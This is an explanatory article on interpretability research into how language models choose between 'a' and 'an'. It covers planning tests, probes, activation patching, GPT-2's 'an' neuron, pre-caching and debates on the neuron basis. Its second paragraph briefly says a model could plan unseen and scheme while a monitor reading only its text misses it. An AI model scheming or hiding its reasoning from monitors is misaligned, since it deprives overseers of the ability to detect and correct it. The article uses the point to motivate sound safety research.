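# How language models choose "a" or "an" before the noun is written

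## Why does choosing "a" or "an" depend on a word not yet written?

The English indefinite article has two forms, "a" and "an", and the correct one depends on the next word. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" could continue with "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper", but not with "a accountant", so whoever writes the article needs some idea of the next word. People manage this without noticing. The task is odder for a language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, because it writes from left to right in small units and cannot go back to change an article that doesn't fit.

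In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this sentence to test whether models plan. They are interested in planning partly for safety reasons, because a model that plans without putting the plan into words could scheme, and a monitor that reads only its text would miss it. Choosing an article is much simpler than scheming. It is about the smallest case in which an earlier word has to fit a later one, which lets researchers trace what happens inside the model.

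### The English rule

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, not its first letter. "Hour" takes "an" because its h is silent, and "university" takes "a" because it starts with the consonant sound of "you". The same rule applies to figures, as in "an $80 fee", since people read the number as "eighty". The choice also varies with accent, so most Americans, who drop the h in "herb", write "an herb", while the British pronounce it and write "a herb".

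The choice also depends on the very next word, whatever its grammatical role. English has "an accountant" but "a good accountant", and "a bookkeeper" but "an honest bookkeeper". Asudeh and Klein (2001), in *Shape Conditions and Phonological Context*, considered a dictionary entry under which "an" selects a noun that starts with a vowel. They rejected it in favor of one based only on the sound immediately to the right, regardless of the grammar of the word. Other words often come between the article and the noun. Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017), in *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, a commentary on experiments with human readers, estimated that in American English a noun comes straight after the article about 30% of the time in writing and up to about 70% in speech. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*,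 call the word straight after the article the "trigger", whether or not it is a noun.

A word's first letter rarely suggests the wrong article. Red Blob Games' *English* (2026) compared first letters with first sounds for 32,455 words and found only 129, or 0.4%, where the letter gives the wrong article. The count leaves out proper names, single letters and initialisms such as "EU". It also counts each word only once, and the 129 include everyday words such as "one", "used" and "hour", so the share in running text could well be higher. Kim and Lee instead counted the units in three models' vocabularies that regularly follow "a" or "an" in Wikipedia. They found 41, 41 and 50 exceptions beside roughly 8,900 to 9,900 regular cases, or about half a percent. A model that went by the first letter would therefore nearly always be right, and only those few dozen exceptions can show whether it goes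 by sound.

### How a transformer writes one token

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token is often a whole word with the space before it, such as " an". The network turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models Kim and Lee examined, the vector has 8,192 entries and passes through 80 layers. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position and adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

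A layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads fetch information from other positions, and attention is the only way information moves between positions, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) note in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. In the models discussed here, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so at the word "is", the network can use "financial" and "records" but nothing that comes after "is". The MLP works at each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron uses one set of weights to read the residual stream and compute a single number, its activation. A second set determines what the neuron writes back, in proportion to that number.

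After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the token's score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the results add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of " an" is 0.41 higher than that of " a", then " an" is about 1.5 times as likely, which gives probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4 if all other tokens have negligible probability.

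The program then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (*Looking beyond the next token*, 2025). The chosen token joins the text, and the network runs again to produce the next. The network spends the same fixed amount of processing on each token, and *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts this with human speakers. So what the model works out about "accountant" can affect the article only if the model works it out at "is" or at an earlier word.

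Training follows the same pattern. The model assigns a probability to each token in a real text, given the tokens that precede it in that text, and training adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. The objective has no separate term for the token after next.

A language model's computation consists of numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers can change any of them and see how the choice of article changes. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another. *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, used this method with two prompts that differ in one word, "apple" or "lemon", to see which activations push the model back toward "an". Ablation sets a part of the model to zero. The part may be a neuron or a feature, which is a direction in the model's activations that an auxiliary network has picked out and that tends to stand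 for one concept. If the model stops writing "an" without the part, the part helped produce it. Steering adds to an internal direction or alters it to push the output one way. Kim and Lee, for example, replaced the value along one direction with its average from cases that call for the other article.

### What an ideal predictor would do

A model could write grammatically without looking ahead if it always wrote "a" and then chose only among words that fit, such as "bookkeeper" and "clerk". But it would never produce "an accountant", and it would be poor at predicting text that people write.

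The rules of probability give the standard for a good one. Assume that the people who wrote the text obey the article rule. Then "an" never appears without a word that starts with a vowel sound behind it, and its probability is a sum over all such words:

P(an | context) = Σ P(an, then *w* | context), over all words *w* that begin with a vowel sound

The context is the text so far, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented figures, that the sentence about financial records continues with "an accountant" half the time, with "an auditor" one time in ten, with "a bookkeeper" three times in ten and with "a clerk" in the remaining tenth. The ideal predictor then gives "an" a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and "a" gets 0.4. Writing either article changes the odds for the word that follows:

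| Trigger word | Before the article | After "an" | After "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| auditor | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| bookkeeper | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75 |
| clerk | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

Once "an" is written, "bookkeeper" and "clerk" are ruled out, and the other two nouns share all the probability in the same proportion as before. The probability of "accountant" becomes 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. This is Bayes' rule, which Yan and colleagues apply to human readers, who can revise their expectations of the noun when they see the article. Multiplying the probability of "an" by the probability of "accountant" given "an", 0.6 × 0.83, gives the original 0.5. This is the chain rule of probability, and it is why a model that outputs one token at a time can still assign the right probability to a whole phrase.

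The example is simpler than real English because it has no adjectives. If one in ten of the texts about accountants read "a good accountant" instead, 0.05 would move from "an" to "a", and "an" would fall to 0.55. A reader who saw "a" then couldn't rule out "accountant", which would still have a one in nine chance of being the noun.

The more likely article does not always fit the most likely noun. If the probabilities were instead 0.4 for "accountant", 0.35 for "bookkeeper" and 0.25 for "clerk", "accountant" would still be the most likely noun, but "a" would have a probability of 0.6, the combined probability of the other two nouns. A model that always takes the most likely token would write "a" and then "bookkeeper".

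Training pushes a model toward such numbers by penalizing it on each token according to the token's surprisal, the logarithm of one divided by the probability that the model gave it. In base 2, the unit is the bit. In the context of the first set of figures, a model that always gives "an" a probability of 0.2 and "a" 0.8 when an article is due incurs 2.32 bits whenever the text has "an" and 0.32 whenever it has "a", or 1.52 on average. The ideal predictor averages 0.97. The gap of about half a bit is how much a model can reduce its average penalty by using information about the trigger word, and the whole reduction comes on the article itself. Ordinary next-token training therefore rewards a little foresight.

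To describe where that reward acts, Rofin and colleagues split the training signal behind a feature into three components. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor can do without it. Direct learning comes from predicting the very next token. Pre-caching comes from predictions at later positions, which can read the feature through attention. Circuit sharing occurs because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned for one position also runs at others. At "is", information about how the trigger word will sound helps predict the very next token, so direct learning could produce it unaided. Circuit sharing may well contribute, since the weights that have to predict "accountant" after "an" are also used one step earlier. With pre-caching, the model could compute useful information at a word such as "records" and read it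 at "is". *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* found little pre-caching in models of GPT-2's size and more in larger ones. It concluded that in small models, the information that helps with later tokens is mostly a by-product of computation that already served the current one.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a theoretical paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the chain rule and proves an exact correspondence between models that write token by token and models that score whole texts at once. It ties the correspondence to an equation from reinforcement learning in which the value of a step includes the value of what can follow. In that sense, a perfect next-token predictor always takes the future into account. But the correspondence is between mathematical functions, and many different computations can produce the same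 function, so none of this shows what the network computes.

To predict the article, an optimal predictor needs only the total probability, 0.6, not the list of words that contribute to it. A network might give "an" a high score by combining the probabilities of several nouns, by selecting "accountant", or by having learned that text about financial records tends to precede "an", without representing any noun. The article alone doesn't show which of these methods the network used.

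## What would show that a model plans the noun?

A model could write "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" in at least three ways. Under the direct association hypothesis, the context alone favors "an", and the network need not represent any noun at "is". Under the weighted guess hypothesis, the network represents several nouns at once, and each favors its own article in proportion to that noun's probability. Under the commitment hypothesis, one noun dominates and determines the article, and the model keeps to that noun even if something later favors another word.

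The hypotheses differ in what should happen if a researcher erases the representation of "accountant" at "is". Suppose again that the probabilities are 0.5 for "accountant", 0.1 for "auditor", 0.3 for "bookkeeper" and 0.1 for "clerk".

| Hypothesis | Nouns represented at "is" | Probability of "an" | After erasing "accountant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct association | none needed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weighted guess | all four, by probability | 0.6 | 0.2 |
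| Commitment | "accountant", far ahead of the rest | near 1 | near 0 |

Under a weighted guess, "auditor" would be the only noun left that takes "an", with 0.1 of the remaining 0.5 probability. A committed model would switch to "bookkeeper", the next most likely noun, and write "a". These figures are idealized, and a real network could mix the methods or use different ones for different sentences. The two methods would also give almost the same results if "accountant" started at 95%, so telling them apart requires sentences whose likely nouns are closer in probability.

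Direct association is easier to test, as a verb experiment by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) shows. In *What's the Plan?*, they asked Google's Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. They began the answer with "Now there", so the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number. They call it improvisation if the model works out the verb without representing the answer, which it might do, for instance, by detecting that the two numbers differ by exactly one.

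They then steered the model at the question mark, using the average difference in activations between questions with the answer 1 and questions with the answer 3. When the right answer was 3, steering toward 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On the question about keys, the rates were 93% and 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt by hand never produced "1", so the steering must have changed something about the number too. But steering from 1 toward 3 produced "are" in 52.8% of cases and never "3", as improvisation would predict. Maar and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and it is hardly stronger than that.

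### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two causal conditions for planning. Suppose the input has *n* tokens. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to write a specific token or concept at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. In the sentence about financial records, the article comes at *n* + 1 and the noun at *n* + 2, so the noun is as close as a planned word can be. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that the later word fits into, which here is just "an".

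A model can plan forward without planning backward. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation of Austin probably does nothing to produce "is". If so, the model is not planning backward.

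A model that chose "an" by direct association would fail the backward condition even if it represented "accountant" for some other reason, because that representation wouldn't have produced the article. A weighted guess could meet both conditions, since neither limits the model to one noun. So a model can plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense without settling on one noun.

Maar and colleagues define the same two terms differently. For them, forward planning creates representations that encode properties of a later goal word, and backward planning uses those representations to generate the words before it. A direction that encoded only "starts with a vowel sound" would count as such a representation, but it wouldn't satisfy Hanna and Ameisen, who require a specific word or concept. The difference matters for articles because an ideal predictor can choose the article from the sound alone.

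Maar and colleagues add a standard for successful planning. The representation must affect whether the goal word appears, and the words in between must make that word more likely. They check this in poetry by deleting the first line of a couplet and having the model fill in the last word of the second. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the earlier words in the second line make the rhyme more likely, a model that sees only "And stood for years, enduring every" should still produce a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance.

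An article almost automatically meets the requirement that earlier words make the goal more likely. In the example with four nouns, writing "an" raises the probability of "accountant" from 0.5 to 0.83, and it would do so even if direct association had produced the "an". Evidence of planning must therefore show that a representation of the noun caused the article.

### Decoding a word does not prove that the model uses it

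Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict something, such as a later word, from a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the later word. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the future tokens of a model that only ever counts in twos (0, 2, 4, 6...), which takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. At "is", a probe might predict "accountant" merely because the activations show that the text is about finance.

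Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a wide gap between how well probes could predict a rhyme from a model's activations and how much those activations affected the rhyme it wrote. They gave 14 open models from three families the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes at the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break, at every layer, with those from a run whose first line ended in a different rhyme, such as "fear". This switched 67% of the second lines to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but 7% or fewer in each of the other 13 models.

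In Llama-3.1-70B, the same swap changed the rhyme in 75% of cases when made at the last word of the first line, compared with 2% at the line break. The model has information about the rhyme at the line break but seems to take the rhyme from "fright" itself. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply collect information through attention, without that information being used later. Each rate comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the differences are large.

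### The animal in the story

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, treated successful probing as enough to show planning. In one of their six tasks, they gave a model the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe then had to predict which of four animals the model would choose, using only activations from the prompt. The probe did clearly better than chance, even when trained on one collection of stories and tested on another. The researchers also wrote that further study was needed on whether such representations influence what the model writes.

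To answer that question, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with 1,000 stories, kept the cases with the four most common animals, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt. They scored the probes by F1, which combines how often a probe is right when it predicts an animal with how many of that animal's cases it finds. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. The probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3-8B at every layer but the first, and close to 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. On the other Qwen-3 models they stayed below 0.5.

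To test whether the models used this information, Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They copied the activations at the second prompt's last token into the first prompt's run, at all layers, and let the model continue. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in under 10% of cases in every model tested, and in more than 70% it still wrote the original animal. The swap worked best in Llama-3-8B, the one model that Dong and colleagues had also used. Even this low success rate may overstate the influence of the probed information, because the swap also forces the model to begin with the second prompt's first word, and a different opening can lead to a different animal.

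The information could instead be spread over several positions. The swap changed only one token, so the model could still use attention to read the rest of the original prompt, including the story's first sentence, and get the animal from there. Hanna and Ameisen concede that if several features determine the animal, an intervention would have to change all of them to have a strong effect. Testing a single position can also be misleading. In Ma and Rui's experiments, someone who tried only the line break in Llama-3.1-70B would have missed the strong effect one token earlier. When Maar and colleagues steered models toward a different answer to a question, they recovered only part of the target word's usual frequency and concluded that answer planning is probably distributed across positions and layers.

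So the swap shows that the last token alone seldom determines the animal, but it can't rule out a plan held elsewhere in the prompt. There may also be no plan. A story about a pond makes a frog likely. A probe can pick up the pond before the sentence begins, and the model can use it when naming an animal.

Another reason Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models plan here is that the sentences give little indication of which animal will appear. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage where a father and daughter are polishing a car. A cat or an owl would fit equally well. The article doesn't narrow the choice either, because "a" agrees with "small".

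The same kind of swap can't show how the model chooses the article. The model computes the article's logits from the final activations at "is", so replacing all of those activations with ones from another prompt would bring in the other prompt's article, whatever mechanism had produced it. A useful test has to change only the representation of the noun. If erasing "accountant" at "is" doesn't stop the model from writing "accountant" later, the noun may still have been represented there, because the model can work it out again from "financial records" after writing the article.

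### Computing for the next token and for later ones

Looking ahead can also mean pre-caching, in which a model computes something now because it will help later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares pre-caching with another explanation for why activations at one token are often useful for predicting later tokens. In this alternative, called breadcrumbs, whatever best serves the current prediction also happens to help later, without any training pressure to do so.

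To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu, Morris and Levine changed how models learn. In ordinary training, an error at one token also adjusts how the model processes earlier tokens, because attention carries the results of that processing forward. In their "myopic" training, the model can still use what it computed at earlier tokens, but an error at the current token no longer adjusts that earlier computation to make it more useful for the current one. If ordinary training gives much better predictions than myopic training, the model must benefit from pre-caching.

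They first tried it on an artificial task that rewards storing results for later. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually only has to repeat the current one, but at random steps it has to give the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers *x*. Computing a number's sine when it arrives doesn't help with the current step, but it can help with the next ten. When the sum was due 30% of the time, a small transformer with ordinary training had an error score of 0.003. The myopic version scored 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

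English text gave a very different result. The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in both ways and measured its average surprisal, this time with natural logarithms. It was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current token scored 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier words, though its training had never rewarded preparing for later words. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of open models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. There the gap between the two kinds of training grew with model size, but they started from existing models instead of training from scratch.

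Choosing between "a" and "an" doesn't need pre-caching. Information about the coming noun already helps predict the next token, so even myopic training would reward the model for computing it at "is". Kim and Lee found evidence that models use this information right away. At the position where the model predicts the article, they changed only the component that carries the expected word's sound, and at the most effective layers this reversed 84% to 90% of article choices, depending on the model.

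Planning and pre-caching can therefore each occur without the other. A representation of "accountant" at "is" that leads the model to write "an" and then "accountant" meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning without any pre-caching. The stored sines are pre-caching, but they don't represent a future word or affect the model's output before they are needed. The small amount of pre-caching in GPT-2 therefore isn't evidence against planning for articles.

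### Could "an accountant" be a single unit?

Hanna and Ameisen also consider the objection that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word split into two tokens. Models often write words that span several tokens. Google's Gemma2 models, for example, split "despair" into "des" and "pair", and few people would say that a model plans "pair" when it writes "des". If "an accountant" works the same way, "an" is just its first piece, and the question of whether the model plans the noun becomes less interesting.

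They reply that models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. The prompt gives the number of dogs at the start and the number that went away. The model has to subtract before it can choose between "is" and "are", and the number comes only after the verb. Smaller Qwen-3 models often get the number right but the verb wrong, and write "there are 1 dog", so in those models, at least, the verb and the number can't be a single unit.

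The reply doesn't settle the matter for articles, though. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan one task at a time, so a model could plan when it chooses verbs and still store common phrases such as "an hour" whole. Kim and Lee tested articles more directly. They gave models invented tokens that had never occurred in training and varied only the component of each token that carries its first sound. As they moved it from consonant to vowel, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models could not have stored phrases containing these tokens, so they must be able to fit an article to a word they have not learned together with one. But the invented token was already in the prompt, inside a Chinese sentence that the model had to translate, so the model had to look up the word rather than come up with it. It might also still produce a phrase as common as "an accountant"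 as a single unit.

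## Which neuron in GPT-2 produces "an", and what sets it off?

In 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo looked for the part of a model that raises the score of " an", rather than for a planned noun. Their work began as an entry in a 48-hour research hackathon. *We Discovered An Neuron* reports that a single neuron in GPT-2 Large is largely responsible for the token. GPT-2 Large, already old and small by then, has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, with 5,120 neurons in each.

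### The apple tree and the lemon tree

Miller and Neo first needed a prompt that would make the model write "an". This was surprisingly hard, and they gave up on the smallest GPT-2 and moved to GPT-2 Large. They settled on "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", after which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. The first sentence is needed to make an article likely, because without it the model tends to continue with something like "picked up".

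For comparison, they replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made the model favor " a". They saved the activations from the apple run and copied them into the lemon run one piece at a time. Their measure was the gap *D*, the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a":

recovery = (*D* after the patch − *D* for lemon) / (*D* for apple − *D* for lemon)

At 100%, the patched lemon run favors " an" as much as the apple run does. At 0%, the patch has changed nothing, and a negative value means it pushed the model further toward " a". For example, if *D* were 1 for apple and −1 for lemon, a patch that recovers 50% would bring the lemon run to 0, where the two articles are equally likely.

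Miller and Neo first patched whole layers. Patching the attention layers suggested that information about "apple" reaches the word "picked" at around layer 26. Among the MLPs, only layers 0 and 31 stood out. The MLP in layer 0 matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does, so they concentrated on layer 31, where patching the MLP recovered 49% of the gap. They then patched each neuron in that layer separately, and neuron 892 alone recovered 50%.

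### Why one neuron can match its whole layer

Neuron 892 alone does slightly better (50%) than the whole layer that contains it (49%). A layer's MLP output is the sum of what its neurons add, and neurons in the same layer can't affect one another, so the other 5,119 neurons together account for about −1%. Some of them may favor " an" and others " a", so that their effects cancel. The −1% is only approximate, because later layers respond differently to each patch.

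Miller and Neo also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. On the apple prompt, *D* moved toward " a" over the first 30 layers and then jumped toward " an" after the MLP in layer 31. They think the earlier layers mostly predict that an article comes next, which favors " a" because it is more common. The jump suggests that layer 31 is responsible for the whole shift to " an", but patching attributed only half of the effect to it.

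The logit lens and patching measure different things. The logit lens shows what layer 31 adds to the score in a single run, including anything it would have added for another fruit. Patching compares two runs, and after the patch, layers 32 to 35 still process a text about a lemon tree. They can push the score back toward " a", and Miller and Neo guessed that the MLP in layer 33 did so. So " an" can overtake " a" at layer 31 even though that layer accounts for only half of the difference between apple and lemon.

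"Largely responsible" is therefore a generous description of neuron 892, even for this one pair of prompts. Patching shows what the neuron can add to the lemon run, but not that the model would stop writing "an" after the apple-tree prompt if the neuron were switched off.

### What the neuron writes

GPT-2 reads and scores a token with the same stored vector, the token's embedding. The dot product of that embedding with a neuron's output weights, the ones that determine what it writes, therefore tells how much the neuron raises the token's logit per unit of activation, apart from the final rescaling. Miller and Neo call this number congruence:

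congruence = (neuron's output weights) · (token's embedding)

Neuron 892 has a much higher congruence with " an" than any other neuron in the model. Its next highest congruences are with "an", " An" and "An". In effect, it adds the embedding of " an" to the residual stream. Patching alone could not have shown this, because a neuron that lowered the score of " a", or one that activated a later neuron that adds " an", could have produced the same patching result.

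Congruence doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron with half the congruence of another contributes just as much if its activation is twice as high, so the most congruent neuron doesn't necessarily contribute the most in a given sentence.

To see whether neuron 892 had the same effect in other text, Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web text, books, code and academic writing. They grouped the positions by the neuron's activation. The higher the activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The trend was noisy, perhaps because the model also produces " an" with other neurons, several of which have a fairly high congruence with " an".

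In the same 10 million tokens, " an" occurred 12,000 times but was the top prediction only about 1,500 times. Miller and Neo concluded that the model systematically underpredicts " an", and suggested that smaller models fall back on the more common " a". But these counts don't measure how much the model underpredicts it, because even an ideal predictor would rank " an" first less often than it occurs. Wherever " an" has a probability of 40% and " a" has 60%, the ideal predictor always ranks " a" first, though " an" follows in four cases out of ten. A fairer test would compare the average probability the model gives " an" with how often it occurs. Still, the eight-to-one ratio is large enough that some real bias seems likely.

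### Neurons for other words

Miller and Neo then tried to find token-specific neurons from the weights alone. For each token, they found the most congruent neuron and measured how far its congruence exceeded the runner-up's. This method led them to neuron 1921 in layer 28, for " though". Its activation tracked that token poorly because the neuron also promotes " however".

So they added a second condition: the token must also be the one that the neuron promotes most. The best match was neuron 4142 in layer 33, for the token "i". In all five of the best pairs, the neuron's activation closely tracked how often the model predicted the token. One of the five was for "an" without a space, which normally occurs inside a word and has a separate neuron in layer 34. Miller and Neo still didn't claim that congruence measures how responsible a neuron is for a token. Several less congruent neurons could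 produce the token together, attention heads could produce it directly, and later layers could cancel the neuron's output.

Both sharing and cancelling seem to be common. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies each of the small and medium GPT-2 architectures, trained from different random starting points. They found many neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. These "prediction neurons" become more common from about the middle of the network onward. Near the very end, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of such a set, become much more common.

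The suppression neurons fire more often when the next token is one they suppress. A neuron that lowers the score of years, for example, is most active when a year is plausible. Gurnee and colleagues infer that a model combines several imperfect neurons, some raising a token's score and some lowering it, into a better estimate than any one of them could give. They didn't examine GPT-2 Large, but if its last layers suppress " an" in this way, that could be one reason patching neuron 892 recovered only half of the gap.

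They also checked whether the copies had learned the same neurons, by comparing activations over 100 million tokens. Depending on the model, only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other copies. In the later layers, almost all of these were prediction neurons or related types. So a second GPT-2 Large might well have a neuron for " an", but the low overall rate is a reason to check.

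### What activates the "an" neuron

Miller and Neo looked only briefly at what sets neuron 892 off. A neuron fires when the residual stream lines up with its input weights. For neuron 892, this alignment began to grow at about layer 16, and no single layer stood out as its source. They also noticed that the neuron's input weights resemble the embedding of " an". They describe the neuron as at least partly a signal booster, because it responds to a leaning toward " an" that is already in the residual stream and strengthens it.

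This fits with the logit lens result that " a" is ahead until layer 31, because both articles' scores can rise at the same time. But it also means part of the choice happens before neuron 892 fires, so the neuron can't explain that part.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model represented "apple" as the next noun. The word is already in the prompt, and the first sentence gives a pattern to copy, in which a pear tree leads to a pear. The model could retrieve "apple" by attention, as the result for layer 26 suggests, and use its sound. It could also have learned that "an" is more likely when "apple" occurs nearby, without treating the apple as the thing picked. In either case, the signal could reach neuron 892, and replacing "apple" with "lemon" would weaken it. The sentence about financial records is a harder test because the model can't copy "accountant" from the prompt.

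### Attention heads that recognize a phrase

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) traced such neurons back to the attention heads that activate them. They call a neuron a next-token neuron if its output weights closely match a token's embedding. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the closest match in each of the last five layers. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. Then they cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. This shortened one news article to a few words about baseball stadiums, ending in "can come and", where the next word is "go".

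The dot product of a head's output with a later neuron's input weights measures how much the head directly drives the neuron. Neo and colleagues counted a head as active on a prompt if this number was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. They focused on heads that were active on a quarter to three quarters of a neuron's prompts, since these might respond to one use of a word but not others.

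The researchers showed GPT-4 prompts on which a head was active and prompts on which it wasn't, and asked it to explain the difference. They then tested the explanation by having GPT-4 predict, from the explanation alone, whether the head would be active on each of ten new prompts.

Some heads were quite specific. One activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". One head activated the neuron for "number" in rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another activated it for identification, as in "passport number". In the medium-sized GPT-2, a head activated the neuron for "but" after "no choice".

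On average, though, the explanations were weak. The score, which averages GPT-4's accuracy on the two kinds of case, had a mean of 0.575 in GPT-2 Large, while guessing would give about 0.5. Explanations for heads that drive randomly chosen neurons in the same layers scored even lower. When Neo and colleagues switched heads off, the probability of the expected word fell more on prompts where the head had been active, in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested. The difference was statistically clear, but the drops were small, perhaps because other heads do the same job or take over when one is missing.

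These heads show how a model could choose an article by direct association. A head that responds to "no choice" and activates the neuron for "but" doesn't need to represent anything that comes after "but". Similarly, a head could respond to "a quarter of" and activate the neuron for " an" because "an hour" often follows, without representing "hour". Such a head would be less useful in the sentence about financial records, where the article depends on which job the description fits.

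GPT-4 also consistently failed to explain one kind of head, which was active only when the prompt repeated an earlier phrase. It attributed the activity to the prompt's length or to something vague, such as "a more complex context". The apple prompt repeats most of its first sentence, so heads of this kind may help to activate neuron 892. If so, automated descriptions would be least reliable for the prompt on which Miller and Neo found the neuron.

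### Can a single neuron still be trusted?

Soon after the discovery of the "an" neuron, many researchers stopped focusing on neurons, because a single neuron often fires on inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. Researchers turned to features instead. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, prefer the features of transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer.

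In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, another kind of auxiliary network, and used neurons to trace how models reach their outputs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

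One of his examples is a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to fire on unrelated text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it only looked at preceding words. The "an" neuron would be easy to misjudge in the same way, because the contexts that lead up to "an" can be about anything and share only the word that comes next.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes a similar point with experiments on both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of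 the time or less. *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context, so what it writes varies much less than what sets it off. Congruence, which Miller and Neo calculated from the output weights, measures what a neuron writes.

The "John" neuron also shows that Miller and Neo's search would need a change for current models. It promotes "John" when its activation is negative, because it then writes the reverse of its output vector. GPT-2's activations barely go below zero, so they only had to look for high positive congruence. The same search in Llama could miss a neuron that produces " an" when its activation is negative.

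It is less clear how much of a model's output depends on a few neurons. In the Goodfire study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts, the model's loss, or average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Their short descriptions of neurons also distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. A harder test for an "an" neuron would be to tell passages that continue with "an" from those that continue with "a". Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

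In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in their loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons support everything the model predicts at that point, not just the choice of article, so choosing " an" could take far fewer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether such methods work on models whose design isn't public.

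*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons. A neuron that clearly writes " an" could therefore receive its signal from a mixture of directions that is much harder to read.

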